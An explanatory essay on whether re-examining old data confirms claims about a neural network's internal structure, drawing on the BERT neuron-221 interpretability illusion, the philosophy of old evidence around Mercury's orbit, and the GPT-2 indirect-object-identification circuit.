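# Does retesting a theory of a neural network's internal structure on old data confirm it?

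## What a claim about a network's internal structure says, and what counts as old data

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers in this field make structural claims, which are claims about what a network represents or computes inside. They claim, for example, that one neuron responds to song titles, that a few components together copy a name from one part of a sentence to another, or that a network trained on lists of game moves keeps track of the board. A structural claim could be true of one network and false of another even if both produce identical outputs.

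A structural claim usually begins with one model, one set of inputs, some measurements and several choices about how to analyse them. When critics object, the claim's defenders often re-examine the same setting. Whether this adds any support for the claim depends a lot on what has changed since the first analysis.

### The neuron that seemed to mean song titles

BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, converts a sentence into lists of numbers that other programs can use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked whether single neurons in the model had meanings that a person could identify. Following a common method, they ran many sentences through the model, sorted them by how strongly each one activated a chosen neuron, and looked for something that the top sentences shared.

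Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to encode song titles, or perhaps the odd syntax of such questions. The team then ran the same unmodified model on 58,645 passages from Wikipedia. The top sentences there opened with dates and concerned a football club's stadium plans, an RAF pilot who rammed a German bomber in 1940, and a record contract for the band Queen. Among 198,085 sentences sampled from online novels, the top ones described characters pulling something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

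To find out whether neuron 221 was an exception, the team added a fourth collection, of random Wikipedia sentences, bringing the total to 624,712 sentences. For each sentence they kept the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes at a special marker placed before the first word. These numbers are commonly used to represent the whole sentence. Any direction in this 768-dimensional space gives every sentence a score, the dot product of the sentence's numbers with the direction. A neuron is the special case in which the direction has a single 1 and 767 zeros.

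Annotators then read sentences in sets of ten. Some sets held the top ten sentences for one of 25 neurons, some held the top ten for one of 33 randomly chosen directions, and 29 sets held sentences picked at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not how the team had selected its sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and in 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences, so they were mostly seeing something real. But the patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a clean pattern is not evidence of a natural unit of the network.

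Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect to three sources. First, the collections occupy regions of BERT's space distinct enough that a simple linear classifier can usually identify a sentence's collection. The highest-scoring sentences along one direction therefore come from unrelated neighbourhoods. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together within a neighbourhood, so the top ten tend to resemble one another whatever the direction encodes. Third, some annotators saw patterns more readily than others, with rates from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

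The study did find that some of BERT's directions keep a meaning from one collection to the next, though reading the top ten sentences is a poor way to find them. It took 915 common words and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose through five bands. Within a single collection, this held for 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs, where chance would give 1.7%. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would give for all four.

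Among these Quora questions, the ones that activate neuron 221 most are about songs. That was true in 2021 and will stay true however often anyone checks it. The structural claim, that the neuron encodes song titles, is separate, and it failed on Wikipedia.

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025) treat any description based on top examples as a hypothesis to be judged by how well it predicts, and they complain that the field has often mistaken such hypotheses for conclusions. By 2025 and 2026, language models were doing much of the checking. One model writes an explanation of a neuron or similar unit, and a second uses it to predict how strongly the unit will respond to each token of held-out text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) compare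 this method with others that test only whether a passage, or a marked word in it, fits the explanation. The held-out text should share nothing with the text used to produce the explanation, as Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (*Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, 2025) insist.

### The parts of a network and the tools for examining them

BERT is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly updates a list of numbers for each one. The numbers it computes internally for a given input, such as the value of neuron 221, are called activations.

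Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe the running list as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back, so at any depth the stream is roughly the sum of everything written to it so far. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text, only from earlier tokens to later ones in GPT-type models and in both directions in BERT. The 768 numbers in the neuron study are the final state of the stream at one position.

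A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, such as whether a sentence mentions a song. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

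Researchers learn what a network uses by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove or overwrite a component's activations and observe the effect on the output. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is", save the activations, then run it on "The capital of Germany is" while replacing one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, that component carries information the answer depends on.

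These tools test different parts of a structural claim. Millière and Buckner adopt a philosophical account on which an activation pattern represents a feature only if it meets three conditions: it carries information about the feature, it influences the model's behaviour in a way that matters to the task, and it can misrepresent, as when it signals a song title where there is none. Sorting sentences by activation tests only the first condition. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied which sentences produce a high value in neuron 221, but did not test what effect that value has.

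### Why "old data" is ambiguous for a network

In astronomy it is fairly clear which data are old, because a planet's position is recorded on a particular night. Philosophers can therefore agree on which facts were known before a theory, even when they argue over whether those facts can support it. The standard example is Mercury's orbit.

Because a trained network is a file, anyone can run the same Quora questions through the same BERT and record numbers that nobody recorded in 2021. The version in the study has twelve layers, each of which leaves 768 numbers per token in the residual stream, so a twenty-token question yields more than 180,000 activations there, not counting those inside the attention heads. The neuron study kept 768 of them. The weights and the question had fixed the rest before anybody looked, so in one sense they are old data too, and a rerun produces nothing new. But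 the song-title reading didn't use them, and some of them might have counted against it.

The sentences raise the same puzzle. An annotator who reads only the top ten Quora questions leaves 164,236 unread. The question ranked five-hundredth is in the old collection but played no part in the interpretation.

It is therefore better to ask which parts of the original work a retest keeps, since it can keep them all or change any of them. The original data behind a structural claim consist of the model, the inputs, the measurements and the analysis choices. For neuron 221, those choices included using the last layer rather than an earlier one, using the start marker rather than an average over all the words, reading ten sentences rather than a hundred, and counting something as a pattern once three of the ten showed it.

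### Six kinds of retest

The following list of retests runs from one that changes nothing to one that tests something the original work never measured. Each one tests the claim that neuron 221 encodes song titles.

1. The same computation, run again. Someone feeds the same Quora questions to the same copy of BERT, sorts them by neuron 221, and expects Clapton, Cash and Tears for Fears back at the top. If they do not come back, there was a bug, or a choice that nobody reported. This is less of a formality than it sounds. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 of them produced by AI agents, and over 90% had at least one failure of reproducibility, mostly because code would not run properly. Working code can give different results too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), rerunning one GPT-2 experiment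 with identical code on a different graphics processor moved some scores by as much as 0.21, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

2. A new measure on the same inputs. The questions stay, and the researcher stops reading top tens. She might count how often song titles turn up at every level of activation, or train a probe for song titles and see how much weight it gives to neuron 221. Such a test can go badly for the claim, since questions about songs might be scattered evenly through the ranking below the first ten. The word-frequency analysis by Bolukbasi and colleagues was a check of this type, applied to all the neurons at once. The danger is that someone who already knows the inputs can try several measures and report the one that agrees.

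3. Fresh inputs of the same kind. The researcher collects Quora questions that were not in the first batch. One would expect little to change, but for automatic scores a great deal does. Van der Ben and colleagues scored explanations of features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. When they redrew the example sentences from the same text collection, the ten features with the best scores on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another, for three of their four scoring methods. Average scores across features stayed fairly steady and hid the problem. Fresh examples can also test the wrong thing. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked at a public store of test items in which a language model judges whether marked words fit an explanation.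 Most of the positive examples had been cropped so that the strongest activation fell on the middle word. A rule that ignored the explanation and said yes whenever the middle word was marked got a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models, though Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software because the store did not keep them.

4. Inputs of a different kind. This is the retest that sank the song-title reading, when the sentences came from Wikipedia and from novels. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, recommend it as the standard guard against interpretability illusions. A failure here has two readings. Either the claim was wrong, or it was right about a narrower range of text than its author supposed, and "neuron 221 responds to song titles in Quora questions" could be an honest, if modest, finding. Van der Ben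 and colleagues make the same allowance for features that may be specific to one sort of text. They also found unstable scores between two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a poor excuse.

5. A newly trained or different model. Suppose someone trains BERT again from a different random starting point. Nothing in the training ties the 221st number to its old role, so the claim needs restating before anyone can test it: perhaps that some neuron, or some direction, in the last layer responds to song titles. The restated claim is weaker and gives the researcher 768 neurons to search through, besides all the directions between them. Partial success is common enough to need its own description. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a retest, on openly available models, of a finding that a language model writing verse settles on a rhyme word in advance and stores it at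 the line break. The effect of intervening had the same shape as in the original work. The stored word did not turn up in any of the probes.

6. A consequence of a different kind. The song-title reading came from looking at what drives the neuron up, and it ought to have implications for what the neuron does afterwards. Take a classifier that uses BERT's final 768 numbers to sort questions by topic, and that gives neuron 221 a fair amount of weight. Copy the neuron's activation from a question about a song into the run for a question about tax, and the classifier should lean towards music. Set the neuron to zero, and the classifier should make more mistakes about songs than about other subjects. Neither result follows from the sentences that suggested the claim in the first place.

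The list orders retests by how far they move from the original work, which is not quite the same as how hard they are to pass. The patching experiment could run entirely on the old Quora questions. But a thousand new Quora questions might not help distinguish the theory that the neuron responds to song titles from the theory that it responds to nested quotation marks. People on Quora tend to put song titles in quotation marks, so both theories would predict the same sentences at the top.

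Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note recent calls for interpretability claims that are reproducible and falsifiable. Repeating the original measurement tests whether a claim is reproducible. A falsifiable claim must also rule out some possible result, and repeating the original measurement may never check for that result.

Suppose a critic doubts the song-title reading, and its defender goes back to the Quora questions and finds the songs still there. What does that rerun support? If the critic is not satisfied, should the defender try another measure, other sentences, another model, or an experiment on what the neuron does? And what must a theory of a network's internal structure predict correctly before it counts as validated?

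## Mercury's orbit: when known facts can support a new theory

Mercury travels round the Sun in an ellipse that slowly turns, so the perihelion, the planet's closest point to the Sun, moves forward a little with each orbit. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that the pull of the other planets explains most of this movement but not all of it. Later work put the unexplained part at about 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). At that rate the ellipse would take about three million years to turn once.

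Astronomers tried to save Newton's theory of gravitation by supposing that there was unseen matter near the Sun, including a planet they named Vulcan, which nobody ever found. In November 1915 Albert Einstein derived the missing advance from his new general theory of relativity. According to the theory, the ellipse turns in each orbit by an extra angle, in radians, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how far the ellipse departs from a circle. For Mercury the formula gives about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits the planet completes in a century. Scientists had measured every quantity in the formula for other reasons, so Einstein had nothing to adjust.

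The theory also implied that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, about twice what a Newtonian calculation gives. Nobody had measured this bending in 1915. In May 1919 British astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun from Sobral in Brazil and the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, and later announced that Einstein was right.

Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, reports that physicists at the time found the argument from Mercury enormously forceful, and he conjectures that without it the British would never have mounted the eclipse expedition. The physicists did not treat Mercury as second-rate evidence, although many people first think the eclipse should count for more because Einstein could not have shaped his theory to fit a result that did not exist yet.

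Philosophers say a theory accommodates a fact when the fact was used to build the theory. Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. The argument about Mercury is mostly about what "predicted" must mean for predictivism to be true.

### Does it matter which came first?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), Karl Popper held that a success should count for a theory only if it came from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would have expected to fail. He had in mind Marxists and Freudians, who seemed able to explain any event once it had happened. Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes similarly, by whether each new version of a theory predicted some unexpected fact and whether observers then found it. By this standard,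 the bending of starlight is better evidence for general relativity than Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the 43 arcseconds for decades.

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes the best case for caring whether a prediction came before the data. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 come out as written. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the hundredth toss. The odds against guessing 99 tosses by luck are about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1, so she probably has some method of predicting them.

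Marc Lange changed Maher's example so that the 99 tosses strictly alternate, tails then heads, and both people say that the hundredth will continue the pattern. It then hardly matters who spoke first. The early prediction was a clue in Maher's version that something tied the tosses together, but here anyone can see the connection in the results. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, examines both accounts and concludes that Maher has found no scientifically significant way in which the order in time matters. General relativity is closer to Lange's case, because physicists can check that its equations imply both Mercury's orbit and the bending of light.

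A simpler objection is that a strict reading of Popper has an implausible consequence. If clouds had hidden Mercury from every observatory until 1920, the 43 arcseconds would have counted as strong evidence instead of weak evidence, even though the planet's motion and Einstein's equations would have been the same. The historian Stephen Brush has argued that physicists did not give the light-bending result extra weight for being new.

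Old data can even have an advantage. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*, argues that data a theorist accommodated are less likely to have been manipulated or fabricated to suit the theory. Le Verrier could not have adjusted his figures to fit a theory that appeared 56 years later, whereas the astronomers of 1919 knew which number they were looking for.

### Did Einstein build the theory to fit Mercury?

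In 1973 Elie Zahar proposed that whether a fact supports a theory should depend on whether it was used to build the theory, rather than on when it was discovered. Evidence is use-novel if the theorist did not build the theory to fit it, even if everybody already knew about it. Zahar's example was Mercury. He argued that Einstein had not used the planet's known behaviour in constructing general relativity. The reasoning is that a theory built to fit a fact will fit it even if the theory is false, but if the theorist never used the fact, the fit needs explaining.

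In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso applied an earlier version of the theory to Mercury and got 18 arcseconds, and Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. He certainly had Mercury in mind, then, but this leaves open whether he used it to develop the final theory. Jarrett Leplin and others object that a theory's standing should not depend on the answer, since a theorist's hopes and intentions have no bearing on whether the theory is true.

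In his mature account, John Worrall asks whether anyone needs the fact to arrive at the theory, so the theorist's biography does not matter. He treats a theory as a core claim with free parameters, which are quantities the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light, for example, does not fix the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate that wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern then supports the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length, but only if there are other grounds for thinking light is a wave. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports the wave theory without this condition.

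Mercury's orbit easily passes Worrall's test, because nobody needs the 43 arcseconds to write down Einstein's formula. The American astronomer Asaph Hall had proposed a different explanation in 1894. In Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of distance. Hall observed that if the exponent were 2.00000016 instead of 2, Mercury's perihelion would advance as observed. He had chosen the exponent to fit Mercury's orbit, so the orbit could hardly be an argument for changing the law. But the new exponent would also turn the Moon's orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds each century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled that out.

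Some philosophers have gone further and claimed that a theory never gains any support from facts used in building it. Ronald Giere argued that such facts had no chance of refuting the theory. In Colin Howson's counterexample, someone draws a thousand tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 620 are black. The hypothesis that about 62% of the urn's tickets are black comes entirely from the data, and the data support it very well. Worrall can accept this, because nobody doubted the general account of the urn and only the proportion was unknown. The remaining dispute is whether a fact that sets a theory's parameter can also support the theory's core against a rival core.

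### When everyone is already certain of the evidence

Probability offers a more exact way to ask these questions, but it seems at first to make the puzzle worse. Bayesians represent a person's confidence in a theory T as a probability, P(T). When the person learns some evidence E, her confidence becomes P(T|E), the probability of T given E. The evidence supports the theory if P(T|E) is higher than P(T), and Bayes' theorem gives its value:

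P(T|E) = P(T) × P(E|T) / P(E)

Glymour saw what follows if the evidence is old. By 1915 astronomers were certain of Mercury's advance, so P(E) = 1. Something that is certain remains certain on the supposition that T is true, so P(E|T) = 1 as well. Therefore

P(T|E) = P(T) × 1 / 1 = P(T)

and Mercury cannot have supported general relativity at all. The same reasoning would strip Copernicus of the centuries of observations he argued from, and Newton of Kepler's laws. Nor does it help much to say that no measurement is quite certain. P(E|T) cannot exceed 1, so P(T|E) cannot exceed P(T)/P(E). If astronomers were 99% sure of the advance, a theory that began at 0.20 could rise to 0.202 at most.

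Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, says that the argument contains an elementary error. Statisticians routinely analyse old data without making that error. When they work out P(E|T), they calculate how probable the theory T makes the result E, and ignore that they have already seen it. Howson suggested in the 1980s that Bayesians deliberately do the same, using the probabilities a person would have had if she had not known E. A Newtonian who had never heard the figure for Mercury would not have expected an extra 43 arcseconds, whereas a relativist could have calculated them, so learning the figure would have favoured relativity.

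Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, points out that it is not obvious what those probabilities would have been, but he expects some version of the approach to overcome this difficulty. He is more troubled that an account of what would have happened to someone ignorant of Mercury's orbit does not explain why Einstein, who already knew the figure, became more confident in his theory.

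Garber's answer is that Einstein learned something in November 1915 other than the figure: he learned that his theory entailed it. Standard Bayesian theory has no room for such a discovery because it treats every rational person as knowing all the logical consequences of her beliefs. Garber relaxes that assumption and gives an example with numbers. Suppose a scientist assigns these probabilities before doing the calculation:

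| | The theory entails E | The theory does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The theory is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The theory starts with a probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist finds that it entails E, only the left-hand column remains possible, and the theory's probability rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, even though E was certain throughout.

Garber accepts that this would not work for a scientist who had designed the theory to yield E and had known from the start that it would. Her initial confidence in the theory would already reflect the support E gives it. Glymour agreed that discovering a connection between theory and evidence was what mattered, but he thought the interesting question was which connections count as support, and that degrees of belief did little to answer it. Howson later argued that no solution of Garber's type can succeed and that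 an ordinary Bayesian one is available. Others have tried to extend Garber's idea to theories that explain the evidence without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these attempts are either unsound or under-motivated.

Garber and Howson were partly answering different questions. Garber wanted to explain why Einstein changed his mind on a particular day. Someone who wants to know how strongly Mercury's orbit supports relativity today needs to compare how probable each rival theory makes that orbit. That comparison doesn't depend on what anyone knew in 1915.

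### The price of a free parameter

Suppose some quantity must be a whole number from 1 to 100. Theory A implies that it is 37. Theory B sets it equal to a parameter that is equally likely to be any of the 100 values. Each theory starts with a probability of 0.5. Then someone measures the quantity and gets 37.

Theory A gave this result a probability of 1. Theory B contains one version that yields 37 and 99 versions that yield something else, so its probability for the result is the average over them all:

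P(37|B) = (1/100 × 1) + (99/100 × 0) = 1/100

The measurement therefore favours A by 100 to 1, and A's probability rises from 0.5 to 100/101, or about 0.99.

A defender of B might now set the parameter to 37 and point out that B fits the measurement as well as A does. But this version of B was only one of a hundred that shared a probability of 0.5, so it began at 0.005. Both fit the measurement perfectly, so the odds stay at 0.5 to 0.005, which is again 100 to 1 in favor of A.

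A defender of A who cites the 37 a second time would be wrong to multiply 100 by 100 and claim odds of 10,000 to 1. Learning the number already ruled out 99 versions of B, so both theories now give a probability of 1 to the quantity being 37. The ratio of these probabilities is 1 to 1, so the odds do not change. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, compare this mistake to that of a detective who suspects a rich lady because of an earring and some hairs at the scene, and then cites the same evidence as further proof against her.

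New evidence can still support B. Suppose B implies that if its parameter is 37, a second quantity, also between 1 and 100, must be 12. Theory A doesn't restrict this quantity, so under A every value is equally likely. A measurement of 12 favours B by 100 to 1 and brings the two theories back to even odds. Any other value refutes the fitted version of B, and therefore all of B, because the first measurement had already eliminated the other 99 versions. Hall's exponent failed in this way when astronomers applied it to the Moon.

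The example also depends on where theory A came from. Somebody who saw the 37 first and then wrote a theory to match could have done the same for any of the hundred possible readings, and so would not be justified in giving this theory a starting probability of 0.5. John Maynard Keynes thought this was what predictivism got right. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and he argued that this reason and the data together make the hypothesis credible, while the timing adds nothing. Einstein had such reasons, since he wanted a theory of gravitation that was consistent with his earlier work on space and time and that agreed with Newton's wherever gravity was weak and motion slow.

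Steele and Werndl wrote their paper because many climate scientists hold that data used to calibrate a model, meaning to set its uncertain parameters, cannot also be used to confirm it. They call that view far from obviously true. If we add to the example a theory C, whose parameter can only lie between 31 and 40, C gives the reading of 37 a probability of 1/10. The reading therefore favours C over B by 10 to 1, even though defenders of both theories would use it to set their parameters. Using the evidence once both identifies the best version of each theory and shows which theory it supports more.

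Steele and Werndl find the same pattern in Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann's 2002 study of the past two and a half centuries of warming. The study compared models that included both natural and human influences on the climate with models that included only human ones. One uncertain parameter was the effect of aerosols, small particles in the air that on the whole cool the planet. Harvey and Kaufmann looked for the version that best matched the temperature record and for every other version that was not significantly worse. All of these versions included natural influences, and they narrowed the range for the aerosol effect from 0 to −3 to 0 to −1.5. Harvey and Kaufmann had used the temperature record both to calibrate the models and to choose between them, and Steele and Werndl see nothing wrong with that.

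Worrall explains such cases by saying that part of the data sets the parameters and the rest confirms the theory. Steele and Werndl reply that splitting the data this way can discard information about the parameters. The comparison between B and C supports them, because there was only one reading, so no data was left to confirm either theory.

They acknowledge that their defence has limits. The starting probabilities must not already reflect the data, and researchers can break this rule without noticing, for example by considering only models they know will fit. A result can also favour A over B when some theory nobody has thought of is better than both. Because nobody can say how probable an unknown theory would make the evidence, odds of 100 to 1 for A over B do not mean that A is 100 times more likely to be true than false. *Model-Selection Theory*, a later paper by Steele and Werndl,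 describes both the special status of use-novel data and the ban on double-counting as too crude.

### Overfitting and severe tests

Real measurements contain errors, which the example left out. A sufficiently flexible curve can pass through every point on a graph, but it then fits the errors as well as the pattern and predicts new points badly, which is called overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting.

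They imagine two scientists, Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Someone who can inspect both theories can often estimate directly how well each will predict new data. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that this can be done by taking the logarithm of the probability that a theory's best-fitting version gives to the data, then subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. A straight line with two parameters and a log-probability of −20 scores −22. A wavy curve with ten parameters might fit better, at −14, but it scores −24, so one should expect the line to do better on new data. Given these scores, it no longer matters that Penny predicted what Annie accommodated. But if the theories or the methods are hidden, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

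Not everyone accepts Akaike's score. Steele and Werndl note deep disagreements over whether to assess a whole family of curves or a single one, and over whether the aim is truth or accurate prediction. But overfitting is hardly a concern in Mercury's case, because Einstein's formula had no adjustable parameters to fit to the data.

Deborah Mayo asks instead how severe the test was. A test is severe if the claim would probably have failed it had the claim been false. This explains what is wrong with Giere's argument that a theory built from some facts will fit them no matter what. If we calculate the average of a class's exam scores and claim that this is the class average, the claim will fit the scores whatever they are, but a false claim about the average would not. In the example with 100 values, theory B could have fit any reading, so the reading did not test B. The narrower claim that,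 if B is true, its parameter is 37 would have failed on 99 of the 100 possible readings.

Severity also explains why a wide search for patterns is suspect. Mayo discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If researchers check 100 unrelated pairs at the usual 5% threshold, they should expect about five to look significant. A claim based on one of those five has passed a very weak test, because the search would probably have produced some significant results even if none of the experiences were related to the traits.

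The eclipse of 1919 is a harder case. The best plates from Sobral gave a deflection of about 1.98 arcseconds and those from Príncipe about 1.61, but a second instrument at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. The astronomers rejected that result because the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. Popper's followers might call this a convenient excuse. Mayo argues that the distortion hypothesis passed a severe test, even though the astronomers had built it from the evidence it explained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Hudson replies that there was legitimate reason at the time to question whether the plates were unreliable. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo uses one definition of severity for exam scores and another for wide searches. She answers that both express a single idea.

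By this standard, Mercury's orbit is good evidence for general relativity. A wrong theory of gravitation with no adjustable parameters would very probably have given a different figure for Mercury, as Einstein's wrong theory of 1913 did. The 1919 eclipse measurements were new, but their result depended on which photographic plates the astronomers kept.

### Running the same calculation again

The worked example assumed that the reading of 37 was correct. Published numbers are sometimes wrong, and an exact rerun, the least ambitious of the retests described earlier, can reveal such errors.

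Suppose the 37 came from a long computer analysis, and that one published result in ten is wrong. In 6% of cases the program contains an error, and in 4% somebody copied the wrong number into the report. A wrong result could be any number from 1 to 100. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

A colleague takes the same data, runs the same program and gets 37. If the published number was right, the chance of this was 99%, allowing a little for slips of her own. If somebody had miscopied the number, the chance was perhaps 5%. But if the program contains an error, the chance was again 99%, since the error is still there. The three possibilities now have these weights:

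- The number is right: 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891
- The program contains an error: 0.06 × 0.99 = 0.0594
- Somebody miscopied the number: 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.002

For someone who had no reason to expect 37 over any other number, the probability that the result is right has risen from 90% to 0.891/0.9524, or 93.6%. Miscopying is now very unlikely, but an error in the program is as likely as before. To check for a program error, the colleague has to write her own program. Suppose that, if the first program was wrong, hers had only a 5% chance of also giving 37 from the same data. If hers does give 37, the probability that the result is right rises to 99.4%.

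The figure of 37 favours A over B by 100 to 1 if it is correct, and favours neither if it is wrong. If r is the probability that it is correct, the odds in favour of A are 100r + (1 − r) to 1.

| | Probability that 37 is right | Odds for A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Published result only | 90% | 90 to 1 |
| Same program gives 37 again | 93.6% | 94 to 1 |
| Newly written program gives 37 | 99.4% | 99 to 1 |
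| Complete certainty | 100% | 100 to 1 |

Rechecking the original measurement can never raise the odds above 100 to 1, because those are the odds it would support if it were correct. Even if the colleague ran the old program a thousand times, the odds would stay at 94 to 1. A single measurement of the second quantity could shift them by a factor of 100.

A rerun can weaken a theory more than it can strengthen it. If the newly written program had given a number other than 37, the probability that the published result was right would have dropped from 90% to about 9%, and the odds in favour of A would have dropped from 90:1 to about 10:1.

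## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2: new measures and new sentences for an old claim

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the GPT-2 language models, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts that the next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the prediction to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The paper called these heads a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's components that carries out a particular task.

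### Twenty-six heads and three steps

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit carries out a simple algorithm: it finds all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John), removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. A head "attends to" the earlier words from which it copies the most information.

1. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that this word has occurred before, and where. Four induction heads supply much the same signal by a longer route, with help from two previous-token heads.
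2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pick up this signal and turn the attention of later heads away from John.
3. Three name-mover heads then attend to Mary and raise her name's score as the next word.

The other ten heads fit the explanation less well. Two negative name-mover heads make the right answer less likely, and eight backup heads mostly matter only when someone disables the name movers.

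The prompts came from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". Wang and colleagues filled the gaps from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects, and swapped the order of the first two names. This method can produce tens of millions of sentences, all with much the same structure.

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the other (e^3.56 ≈ 35). The correct name had the higher score on 99.3% of prompts.

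This measure ignores every word except the two names. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, so much of the rest went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task as about 80%, which would make sense if an answer counted as right only when the correct name was more probable than every other word in the vocabulary. The circuit is meant to explain how the model chooses between Mary and John, not why it produces a name at all.

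Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. They replaced the activation of one head at a time with its activation on a sentence that had the same template but three unrelated names. They let the change travel only along the direct path from that head to the output, a technique they named path patching, and averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A few heads in the last layers had large effects. The researchers then repeated the procedure to find which earlier heads influenced those, and so on back towards the input.

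To test the whole circuit, they disabled every head outside it. Setting activations to zero tends to give noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaced each activation with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, but removes information about which name occurred twice. With only the circuit working normally, the logit difference fell by 0.46 to about 3.10. The reported faithfulness is this value as a share of the full model's logit difference, or 87%.

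Wang and colleagues left a large part of the network, the MLPs, running whenever they tested the circuit. Each layer of a transformer contains an MLP as well as attention heads, and the MLP processes each position in the text separately. In another experiment, they knocked out every MLP except the first, and the model could no longer do the task.

Their paper makes claims of very different strength. The weakest is that these heads affect the choice of name. A stronger one is that they account for nearly all of it, and a still stronger one is that they do so by carrying out the three-step algorithm.

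### What the 2022 study already knew

Wang and colleagues questioned the 87% faithfulness score. If a network contains two copies of a mechanism and either is sufficient, a circuit with only one copy will still score perfectly. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When the team knocked out all three name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

They therefore knocked out parts of the circuit and checked whether removing the same parts from the full model had the same effect. It did for randomly chosen parts and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09 logits, nearly the entire original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not interpret them.

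They also tried a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and fewer duplicate-token and induction heads. It was about as faithful as the full 26-head circuit and did about as badly in the worst-case search. But its gaps appeared sooner, when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. A circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness without being complete.

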